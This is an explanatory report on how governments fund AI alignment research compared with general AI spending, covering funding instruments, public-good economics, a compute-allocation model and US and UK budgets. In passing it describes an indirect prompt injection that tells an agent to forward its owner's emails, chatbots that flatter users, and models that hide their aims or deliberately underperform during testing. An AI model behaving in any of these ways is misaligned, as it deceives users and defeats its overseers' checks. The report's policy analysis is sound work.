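# Government funding of AI alignment research: how it compares with general AI funding, and the case for targeted programmes

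## What alignment research is and how governments pay for research

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including as the systems become more capable. It is one part of AI safety research, the wider effort to reduce harm from AI. Governments, AI companies and philanthropic foundations pay for it. Governments also spend far larger sums on AI in general, through defence contracts, industrial subsidy, computing infrastructure and university grants. A small part of this spending goes to programmes that accept only work on safety or alignment. People who set science budgets disagree about whether alignment needs such programmes or whether general AI funding will produce the research anyway. The answer depends in part on what counts as alignment and on how public money reaches laboratories.

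### Alignment, safety and security

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment therefore concerns what a system does with its abilities, rather than what it can do. For example, a chatbot that can find the errors in a user's business plan but praises the plan instead has an alignment problem, whereas one that cannot do long division has a capability problem. The definition does not specify whether the intentions that count are the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's.

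Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the training rewards flattery as well as accuracy. Bengio and colleagues class this kind of mismatch as goal misspecification, in which the objective the developers wrote down is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. They also describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits all its training data but is wrong in new situations. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent may learn to run right when its designers wanted it to find the coin.

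One problem in alignment research is how to train a system on tasks whose results people cannot judge. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses the usual name for this problem, scalable oversight. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they favour. This works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Once a model writes proofs or programs that its raters cannot follow, the ratings no longer reflect quality. One proposed remedy, debate, has two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge, in the hope that judging an argument takes less expertise than finding the answer. Researchers can test whether it does, and on which kinds of task.

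The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines the field's aims more broadly. In *Our priority research areas*, it invites work on two problems: designing AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and stopping systems that do attempt such actions from carrying them out. Work on the second problem assumes that alignment may already have failed, but AISI still funds it under the heading of alignment.

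AI safety research is broader than alignment research. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025), a set of slides from a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, gives the example of a driving model trained to recognise cars, pedestrians and billboards. When the model meets a kind of object that was absent from its training data, it labels the object a billboard with 95% confidence and treats the road as safe. The research question is how to make a model detect inputs outside what it has learned, so that the car slows down or hands over to the driver. This failure could kill people, but it comes from a missing ability rather than a wrong goal.

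AI security research, in the narrow sense, protects AI systems from deliberate attack. For example, while reading a web page for its owner, an AI agent might encounter an instruction, hidden there by an attacker, to forward the owner's emails to a certain address. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and they study how developers can make the agent follow its owner's instructions and ignore the planted ones.

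*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes distinguishing the two fields by intent, with safety covering accidental harm and security covering deliberate harm. It gives the example of Alice sending Bob a message over a noisy line. If she adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, Bob can notice when noise has changed a few characters. But an attacker could rewrite the message and compute a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to guard against tampering. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) similarly observes that existing AI safety measures reduce accidental harm but leave clear gaps when someone tries to defeat them.

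In practice, safety and security are hard to separate. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car can cause a crash, which is both a security breach and a safety failure. The official definitions overlap too. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which includes much of what Lin and colleagues would class as security. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for advice on the security of AI agents. In NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Center groups prompt injection and poisoned training data with models that "pursue misaligned objectives", a danger that needs no attacker. US officials can therefore fund alignment research as security research, as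 British officials already do.

### One line of research, several budget headings

These disputes over words matter because anyone who wants to know how much a government spends on alignment has to sort grants by label, and the labels are unreliable.

Sharon Li, the University of Wisconsin-Madison computer scientist who presented the driving example, has received NSF money for safety research through both a safety programme and a general AI programme. Her project with Jerry Zhu on detecting unfamiliar data is one of eleven that NSF announced together, at a total of $10.9 million, under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. That project would plainly count as "safety" in a budget. In 2023 Li also won an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career academics, for a project whose first goal is reliable decisions and "strong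 safety" when a model meets unknowns. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023) records that this money came from Robust Intelligence, one of NSF's general programmes for AI research. The two projects address the same core problem, although the CAREER award also covers how models adapt to new categories and how they behave over the long run.

Her other funders use different names for her work. On her page at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Li thanks the US Office of Naval Research for supporting work on unfamiliar data, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research for supporting a project titled "Human-Aligned Learning in the Open World". The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supports her related project on formal confidence guarantees for the output of language models. Its page *Sharon Li* lists the award under a programme called AI Safety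 Science, and a later version of the page lists it under Science of Trustworthy AI.

Three analysts measuring NSF's spending could count these two awards differently, each using a defensible method. The first goes by programme title and counts one. The second looks for safety aims in the project descriptions and counts both. The third counts only alignment in the strict sense, which concerns what a system does with its abilities, and may well count neither. The gap between safety and alignment is wide even within the reserved programme. Judging by NSF's summaries, only two of its eleven projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois, are clearly about generative AI. Many of the others concern self-driving cars, robots, power grids or learning-based control.

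Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. A grant to improve the method could reasonably count as either kind of research. Readers of any published total for "AI safety spending" therefore need to know who classified the research and by what rule.

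### Five ways of paying for research

Governments buy research through several instruments, which differ mainly in who gets to decide what.

In the traditional, investigator-led grant, a researcher chooses a question and submits a proposal to an agency, where other researchers rank it against competing proposals. Li's CAREER award and the Air Force award are both of this type. AFOSR's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* for the 2027 round of the Air Force scheme offers support to individual early-career scientists who show promise in basic research. A defence agency can therefore fund research that scientists largely direct themselves, and a civilian agency can run a tightly steered programme.

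In a targeted grant call, the funder names the problem and researchers compete to work on it. NSF issued one such call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023, with application deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Award recipients work much as they would under any other grant. One of the call's awards gave Arizona State University $750,000 over four years from October 2023 for *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, is also a targeted call.

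A managed programme gives more power to one person. Other governments copy the model of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where a programme manager picks a technical goal, hires outside teams under contract to pursue it, and can move money between them or drop a team that falls behind. In 2016 DARPA had about 100 such managers running roughly 250 programmes, which lasted three to five years on average. The managers also serve limited terms. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says they have trust, autonomy and room to take risks in a flat organisation. DARPA mentions in passing that when a programme ends, its manager usually leaves, and there may be nobody left to answer questions about the work.

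A studentship pays for one doctoral student's stipend, fees and usually some training costs. It is meant to train a researcher as much as to produce results. The funder normally gives the money to a university, which selects the student, and the student chooses a thesis topic with a supervisor. A funder that wants research on a particular subject can pay for a doctoral centre on it, which narrows the choice of topic but still lets students and supervisors choose the specific question.

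Finally, a government can employ researchers itself, as the UK does at AISI. Ministers can then direct the work more closely than they could in a university department. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, that he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing AI models from any source, and that he had set up a new team on criminal misuse. He also wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and the Institute kept its alignment work under the new name.

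The table gives the usual pattern for each instrument. Individual schemes depart from it.

| Instrument | Who chooses the question | Who chooses the team | How long the money lasts | What the recipients must deliver | Can the funder stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator-led grant | The researcher | The researcher assembles it; the agency selects among proposals on peer review | Commonly three to five years | Progress reports and a final report; no particular result | Yes in law; seldom because results disappoint |
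| Targeted grant call | The funder sets the problem; the researcher sets the question within it | As above, with relevance to the problem as an added test | Commonly one to four years | Reports on work that stays within the stated problem | As above; the funder can also decline to repeat the call |
| Managed programme | The programme manager | The programme manager, from competing bids | Three to five years on average at DARPA | Technical milestones, tests or prototypes | Yes, and managers expect to use the power |
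| Studentship | Student and supervisor, sometimes within a theme | The university | Three to four years in the UK, often longer in the US | A thesis | Rarely, once the student has started |
| In-house institute | Ministers and the institute's leaders | The institute, by hiring | As long as the government renews the budget | Tests, advice and research for government | Yes; leaders can reassign staff at short notice |

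The last column needs a qualification for the United States, where grant rules allow an agency to end an award that no longer serves its priorities. An American grant-holder's security therefore depends on custom as well as law. The instruments also overlap. AISI both employs its own scientists and runs a targeted call, and a manager at a grant agency may give applicants a good deal of informal guidance.

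How a government funds alignment research affects the kind of work that gets done. A funder who wants a working test for deceptive models within three years has reason to prefer funding with milestones and a manager. In parts of alignment, though, it is fair to say that nobody yet knows which questions are the right ones, and there a manager's power to choose the question is worth less and may do harm.

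### Where public AI money goes, and who else pays for alignment

Most public spending on AI goes through programmes that were not designed to answer scientific questions about safety. Defence ministries buy AI systems and pay contractors to develop them. Industry ministries subsidise chip factories and AI firms. Governments also build supercomputers and data centres, or pay for access to them, and fund research grants and doctoral places at universities. Defence budgets include a great deal of research too. DARPA alone had $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, though that sum covers all its fields, including biology and weapons technology, and not just AI.

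The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also pay for alignment research, mostly by employing the people who do it. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. That count excludes unpublished work and covers a broader topic than alignment. Philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences fund university researchers directly and also contribute to government programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's list of backers for the Alignment Project includes British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, and four companies with large AI businesses: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Taxpayers provide only part of the project's £27 million, and only part of the $10.9 million that NSF announced for its eleven safety projects.

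### More money and reserved money

People often conflate the two remaining policy questions: whether alignment research gets too little public money, and whether it needs money reserved for it.

Whether alignment research should get more money is a separate question from whether some money should be reserved for it. A government might decide that alignment deserves more, enlarge its general budget for AI research, and trust good alignment proposals to win their share. Another might think the overall amount is about right but still reserve part of it for alignment, because reviewers in open competitions keep passing over a young field.

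Reserving money for alignment research is different from adding it. Suppose a government spends £100 million a year on AI research in open competition, and alignment projects win £6 million. The government then sets aside £10 million of the £100 million for alignment. If every alignment researcher moves to the new call, alignment gains £4 million and the rest of AI research loses the same amount. If researchers on neighbouring topics also rewrite their proposals to fit the new heading, as someone working on unfamiliar data could do in good faith, the true gain may be close to nothing, even though the official figure is £10 million. Economists call this true gain additionality, meaning the research that would not have happened without the funding.

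Showing that alignment research gets too little money requires a fair count of current spending and some reason to think that the next pound would do more good there than elsewhere. The case for reserving money for it depends instead on whether people who could do alignment work stay away because there is no suitable call for proposals, whether their proposals lose in open competition for reasons unrelated to quality, and whether a reserved fund would attract enough good proposals to spend its money on. Without enough good proposals, the funder would pay for weak alignment projects with money that could have bought strong research on something else.

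## The argument that governments should pay for alignment explicitly

The case for reserving public money for alignment consists of three claims and a conclusion:

1. Governments speed up AI by paying for military and commercial systems, so they share responsibility for the risks. They also buy these systems and need them to be reliable.
2. Companies spend too little on alignment. Much of the benefit goes to rivals and the public, and a company that slows down to do the research may fall behind in a race.
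3. General AI funding will not make up the difference, because researchers propose, and reviewers favour, the kind of work that earns publications and promotions.
4. Governments should therefore fund alignment under its own heading.

Few supporters defend every step of this argument. US policy groups mostly argue from the government's interest as a buyer, and most of the reasoning about companies comes from academic papers. The claim about researchers and reviewers has the least evidence. This is a problem for the argument because, without that claim, a government could enlarge its general AI budget instead of funding alignment explicitly.

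### Governments as sponsors and buyers

In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to bring AI into government-backed science. The White House's senior science adviser nevertheless expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Governments also speed up AI with permits and land. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, asked the White House to create zones where companies could quickly build AI data centres of five gigawatts or more.

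If speeding up a dangerous activity creates a duty to make it safer, governments have such a duty here. Its size is hard to judge because companies, whose worldwide spending on AI IFP puts in the trillions of dollars, would probably build most of these systems without public help. A government could also meet the duty by regulating AI or ending its subsidies instead of funding research.

A more specific argument appeals to governments' self-interest. IFP says that unreliability is slowing the US military's use of AI, because current systems behave unexpectedly in new environments and nobody can see how they reach decisions. DARPA says that industry neglects military needs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, told the White House that businesses will fully adopt AI only once it can reliably avoid major errors. British ministers made a similar case when announcing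 new money for the Alignment Project. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption.

Buyers can often use contracts to protect themselves against unreliable products. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies that sell the most advanced models to the government to prove that their safeguards stop the models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* asks agencies to prefer interpretable AI, whose inner workings people can inspect, for high-stakes uses. But a supplier can only deliver what it knows how to build. A contract that demands good goals will achieve little if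 nobody knows how to check a model's goals.

The buyer's interest is also narrower than alignment. A health ministry that wants a dependable system for reading scans cares about errors over the next few years, and many of those errors come from a lack of ability rather than wrong goals. The ministry would gain little from research on models more capable than any it plans to buy.

Critics who prefer regulation can still object that rules would reduce the risk more than grants. Fox (2025), of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, does not really dispute this in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*. He recommends research funding because he thinks stronger measures lack political support. Few people object to research that prevents cyberattacks or engineered pandemics, so ministers can fund it without much public backing.

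These critics can draw a good reply from Fox's own analysis. He expects companies to use a period of low public attention to make themselves hard to regulate later, by becoming essential to the economy and to national security. If he is right, a government that funds research and postpones rules may be unable to impose them by the time the research is ready. But a regulator can require a test for deceptive behaviour only after somebody has built one that works. The two policies depend on each other, and ministers may wrongly treat the easier one as a substitute.

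### Why companies may spend too little

Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. A published method for detecting deception in AI models fits this description well. Private companies tend to undersupply such goods, and *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) was an early application of this point to AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) returned to the question, drawing comparisons with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

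Research has a fixed, upfront cost, and its results also benefit other firms, which discourages companies from funding it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that these two features probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied, and calls public grants essential.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. IFP says that a developer that protected its models against the best state-backed hackers would also risk falling behind. The safety report also says that companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, such as the victims of sexual images made with AI without their consent.

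Competition does not always reduce safety spending, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that provides the language model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of making it safer. Most alignment research concerns the underlying language model, so this result supports the claim that companies underinvest in safety where it matters most for alignment. The result is theoretical, though, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and that its concern came from economic theory and studies of other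 industries.

Companies also have good commercial reasons to do some alignment research, because customers want chatbots that follow instructions. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments to support alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse, rather than alignment work in general.

Fox roughly estimated that worldwide spending on alignment in early 2025 was less than $400 million a year. He started with $176 million from philanthropy, industry and academia, added $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and left a generous margin for error. His upper limit equals about 0.3% of the venture capital invested in AI start-ups in 2024. Fox infers that even a modest increase would make a large difference.

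More recent company accounts make the absolute figure look out of date. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's registration statement, which puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year did not go to serving paying customers. Anthropic also estimated, from one week's data, that safety took about 6% of its research computing. If all of that 73% counted as research, safety would have received about $240 million in the second quarter. Alignment probably received less, since the 73% includes free users and internal use, and "safety" covers more than alignment. But even half that amount each quarter for a year would exceed Fox's ceiling for the whole world.

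The claim that almost nobody pays for this research is now out of date, at least for work inside the largest companies. But companies may still pay for too little of it. Six per cent is a small share, and a developer will naturally choose safety research that helps its own models.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a £10 million research project would produce a reliable test for whether an AI model is hiding its aims, and that the team will publish the test. Ten developers would each gain £3 million, and the public would gain £70 million in harm avoided. The total benefit would be £100 million, ten times the cost.

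No developer will pay for the project alone, because it would spend £10 million to gain £3 million. Several could share the cost, but each would do better if the others paid.

| Who pays | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for a developer that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | £10m | £7m loss | £3m gain |
| Four developers | £2.5m | £0.5m gain | £3m gain |
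| All ten developers | £1m | £2m gain | No such developer |
| The government | £10m | £60m gain for the public | £3m gain |

At least four developers must share the cost for each of them to come out ahead. But a company has little reason to volunteer as one of the four when each of the other six would gain six times as much. Racing between developers weakens the incentive further. If the project diverts engineers and the resulting delay costs each of the four another £1 million, their small gain becomes a loss.

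In the same example, a grant would be wasted if one developer dominated the market and stood to gain £12 million, because that developer would pay for the project itself. A £10 million grant would then save the company money and produce no extra research.

Governments, like developers, are tempted to let others pay. Grace points out that there is no world government to make countries contribute to a global public good. A country that receives 5% of the £70 million public benefit gains £3.5 million, so it too would refuse to pay £10 million alone. This is a reason for shared funds such as the internationally backed Alignment Project. Fox proposes a much larger one, a Global Alignment Fund. He calculates that if the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes each contributed 1% of government research spending, world spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold.

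People who want the money spent on present harms can fairly challenge the £70 million, which is the most contestable number in the example. The Federation of American Scientists describes AI bias as proven and measurable, with effects on healthcare, housing and hiring. The benefit of alignment research depends partly on dangers whose probability experts dispute. Someone who thinks those dangers are a tenth as likely as the example assumes would put the public benefit at £7 million, which is less than the project costs. The £30 million benefit to developers would still justify the work, but developers rather than taxpayers should then pay for it.

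A government could take money for alignment from subsidies or general AI funding instead of from research on bias. Tools for inspecting a model's reasoning may also help with bias as well as with hidden aims, and the Federation itself supports public funding for interpretability. But when the total science budget falls, as the White House expects for 2027, officials have to say what they would cut.

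### Making developers pay

One objection is that developers should pay instead of taxpayers, because they create the risk and share the benefit. In the worked example, a compulsory levy of £1 million on each developer would fund the project and leave each £2 million better off. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research.

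A compulsory insurance scheme could do something similar. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a rule requiring developers to insure against the harm their systems cause. If the insurer is a mutual, which its customers own, the rule forces all the developers into a joint venture that has reason to fund safety research. Developers could also cooperate voluntarily, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes, though each would again be tempted to let others pay.

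A levy determines who pays for the research, but someone still has to decide what to fund. If the government collects the money, it needs an alignment programme to spend it, so the levy would finance targeted funding, not replace it. If the law instead makes each developer spend £1 million on safety in-house, each will choose the work most useful to itself, and the shared test may never get built. Tax credits, an option Fox mentions, have the same weakness and also reward companies for research they might have done anyway.

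Some economists worry that public money crowds out private money, and studies of other fields have tried to measure how often it does. For alignment, the evidence so far is a few announcements. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the British government's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's total. The programme may have attracted that money, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have spent the same sum on outside researchers anyway.

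OpenAI's stated reasons suggest that the money paid for work its own staff would not have done. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company wants outside teams to pursue ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and to study problems that would matter if today's methods stopped working. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, told Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that the grant complements the company's internal work. Crowding out seems least likely for this kind of research, because it offers a single developer little return. A public grant for making chatbots follow instructions could much more easily replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

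### What a regulator might order a laboratory to do

Governments could also tell developers how to use their computers. Gan's paper works out what this would cost and who should bear it.

In Gan's model, an AI laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, so any extra safety research takes computing power from customers or capability research. A regulator sets the shares to minimise the probability of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must keep the loss of service to customers within a budget. It must also avoid delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival could otherwise overtake the laboratory.

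The danger at any moment is:

monthly hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard from then on. State risk accumulates each month that a model of a given power is in use. Step risk comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Slowing capability research therefore gives safety knowledge longer to grow before dangerous models arrive, but it also exposes people to each model along the way for longer.

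Safety knowledge grows each month in proportion to ½ + ½√(s/5%), where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. The first ½ represents learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what a company learns by studying models already in use. The square root makes returns diminish. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan takes the level of danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that eighteen months pass between AI that can automate programming and AI that outperforms the best human experts, and that the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. Computing power is assumed to double every six months. The laboratory is assumed to begin with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. The results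 below depend on these assumptions.

If the laboratory is allowed to give customers 11.5% less service over the 18 months than they would otherwise have received, it can raise its safety share to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety research in the early months lowers the probability to 51% for the same loss of service. The early schedule works better because what the laboratory learns early protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less service to a given share of computing power while the total is still small. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the early schedule reduces it to 14%.

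Whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or capability research depends mostly on what happens at the end of the 18 months. If customers can immediately use all the machines that capability research no longer needs, they lose a lot from delay, and taking the computing power from them causes a smaller loss. If they cannot, the smaller loss comes from slowing capability research. If a laboratory starts with more than 64% of its computing power in capability research, cutting that research is the better option in either case. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as putting the company above 64%, although the 73% figure includes some computing that was not research.

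None of this involves public money. Gan's model has no prices, and he says it does not settle who bears the financial cost. It also leaves out how rivals would respond to the rules. If a government had been able to shift one per cent of Anthropic's computing spending to alignment in the second quarter of 2026, it would have redirected about $56 million, more than the roughly $34 million that the entire Alignment Project is worth. Grants, however, pay independent researchers whose ideas the laboratory might not pursue.

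To move the computing power, the government would have to know what counts as safety research. Anthropic runs its computers as one pool, and its 6% estimate used best-effort labels. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models' alignment and accept independent audits. Gan notes that the accord reserves no computing power for safety research.

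Mislabelled safety research wastes computing power, but in Gan's model it raises the danger only if neither existing nor additional safety work produces any knowledge. In that extreme case, moving computing power out of capability research makes catastrophe more likely, because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer and learn nothing in the meantime. Under Gan's main assumptions, half of the initial learning needs no dedicated computing power, so slower capability progress still gives knowledge time to build up and lowers the danger.

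### Safety research that makes AI more powerful

Some alignment researchers conclude that public funding for their field could increase the danger from AI by speeding up its development, because safety techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback can also make AI more useful. Guest and colleagues take such worries seriously and describe four ways alignment efforts might backfire.

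In the worked example, suppose the test for hidden aims also helps developers train more powerful models. Each developer's gain rises from £3 million to £12 million, but the faster progress causes the public £80 million in expected harm. The project then leaves the public £10 million worse off, even before counting its cost. Any developer would also be willing to fund the work alone. Capability spillover therefore weakens the case for a grant by lowering the public benefit and making the grant unnecessary.

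Gan adds spillover to his model by letting each unit of safety computing do a fifth as much for capability as a unit of capability research. Under a fixed rule that gives safety 14.5% of computing power, this barely changes the probability of catastrophe, which rises from 58.1% to 58.7%. But because safety research now speeds up progress too, customers lose less service. A regulator who knew this could direct more computing power to safety research and bring the probability down to about 53%.

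Where there is no spillover, by contrast, a regulator loses very little by fixing the shares before knowing how productive safety research will be. At this budget, the best rule chosen in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best rule chosen with full knowledge. These results suggest that finding out whether a line of safety research advances capability is more useful than finding out exactly how well it works.

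This should not reassure a grant agency much. Gan's regulator controls everything the laboratory does, so it can cut back capability research when safety research speeds it up, whereas a research council controls only its own grants. If the council funds work with a large spillover, developers will use the results to advance capabilities faster. It can limit this only through its choice of topics. A test that only reveals bad behaviour probably speeds up AI less than a new way of training models, though a good test also shows developers what to fix.

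### Whether general funding would find the project

The £10 million project, in its original form, is worth £70 million to the public. A government with a large general AI budget might fund it without a special programme, but only if a capable team proposes it and reviewers rank it above competing proposals.

Both could easily fail to happen. A young academic needs publications, and a long attempt to build a test for hidden aims might produce none if the test does not work. Reviewers in a general competition may know little about alignment and feel more confident about a proposal to improve on an established benchmark. Some agencies ask reviewers to consider the benefit to society, but a reviewer cannot easily tell whether that benefit is £70 million or £7 million.

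To continue the illustration with invented numbers, suppose a team has a 25% chance of applying in a given year and a 20% chance of being funded if it does. The project then has a 5% chance of going ahead. A reserved call might raise the chance of applying to 75% and the chance of funding to 40%, which would give the project a 30% chance. The whole argument for reserved money depends on the actual size of that difference.

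There is little evidence that good alignment proposals lose in open competition, or that researchers stay away because they expect to lose. IFP says that understanding how AI models work demands a more ambitious approach than existing grant programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership* calls for investment in overlooked areas of AI research and a national initiative on explaining what models do. These are informed judgements that the research effort is too small, but they are not evidence for either claim. Sharon Li's CAREER award is one example of safety research winning general funding, although a single award proves little in either direction.

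Relabelling is also a problem for reserved funding, and a broad definition of alignment makes it easier. Fox defines alignment as roughly anything that increases society's control over powerful AI, including work on making chatbots resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. Some alignment researchers also argue that a large increase in public money would lower the quality of the field, because officials cannot tell which work is promising and would favour projects with quick, measurable results over the hardest problems. Others reply that machine learning made good progress despite receiving a great deal of public funding as it developed. This reply is stronger for experimental work than for theory, because experiments soon expose ideas that fail, while a weak theoretical idea can survive for years.

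A funder can make relabelling harder by naming a problem precisely enough that a proposal can fail to address it. A call to "detect when a model performs worse on purpose during testing" excludes most existing research, while a call to "make AI trustworthy" excludes almost nothing. Precision has a drawback in a field that still disagrees about its main questions, because a narrow call would also turn away some of the unfamiliar ideas from economics or cryptography that the Alignment Project hopes to attract. The funder can at least check for relabelling afterwards, by comparing what its grant-holders worked on before the call with what they did with the money.

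## What public budgets show

Britain and the United States publish enough data to compare their overall AI spending with their funding for government AI safety bodies. Britain's October 2026 package gave about a fifth of its money to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets about $10 million a year, a five-hundredth of what the White House pledged in July 2026 for AI in science. Both figures cover more than alignment research, because the two bodies also test models and help to write standards. The fractions also depend on how spending is categorised, and the British share can range from 2% to 67%.

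### The United States

NSF, NASA, the Department of Energy and other US agencies pay for civilian AI research out of larger budgets, so any national total depends on how they label their projects.

For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress gave $1.85 billion to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The statement accompanying the bill, quoted by the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* (2026), the $10 million is part of the $55 million. CAISI's share of NIST's AI money is therefore at most about 18%, since the $10 million is a maximum and the $55 million a minimum.

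Congress enacted these sums, although some accounts leave room for doubt. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill on 8 January and the Senate on 15 January, and that it went to the president a week later. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) still described the science money as pending on 2 February, when a separate package containing the defence budget was stuck. But by June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* adds that CAISI received $10 million, the same as in the previous two fiscal years. The models it tests became far more capable over that period.

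Little of this money has to go to alignment. For example, the same bill directs NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. NIST could learn from that work which country is ahead without learning whether any model pursues its users' aims.

The $5 billion for AI in science is much larger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced it to the House science committee on 22 July 2026. Kovac reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. It is therefore part of the science budget, and adding it to the agencies' own budgets would count the same money twice. It will help fund the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to use AI in government science that had no defined budget when it began in November 2025.

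At that hearing Kratsios also said that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He did not attach a sum to this.

Defence spending is larger still and harder to measure. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 listed $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so it is a poor measure of AI research, and it is only what the Pentagon asked Congress for. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists the AI items in the defence bill that Congress passed in February 2026, without giving a total. One item is an extra $40 million, four times CAISI's annual budget, for technology cooperation among the United States, Britain and Australia, which covers AI along with undersea, quantum and hypersonic technology.

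The table sets CAISI's $10 million beside each of these sums.

| Spending | Sum | CAISI's $10m as a share | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI research and measurement, fiscal 2026 | At least $55m | At most 18% | Appropriation that includes CAISI |
| All of NIST, fiscal 2026 | $1.85bn | 0.5% | Appropriation, mostly for work unrelated to AI |
| All of NSF, fiscal 2026 | $8.75bn | 0.1% | Appropriation for every science NSF supports |
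| AI in science, July 2026 | $5bn | 0.2% | Pledge drawn from agencies' budgets |
| Defence autonomy, fiscal 2026 | $13.4bn | 0.07% | Request, including purchases of vehicles |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from what each denominator includes. Drones are expensive, for example, and a standards office doesn't need as much money as a fleet of them. The fairest of the five comparisons is with NIST's own AI funding, and CAISI's share of that is reasonably large.

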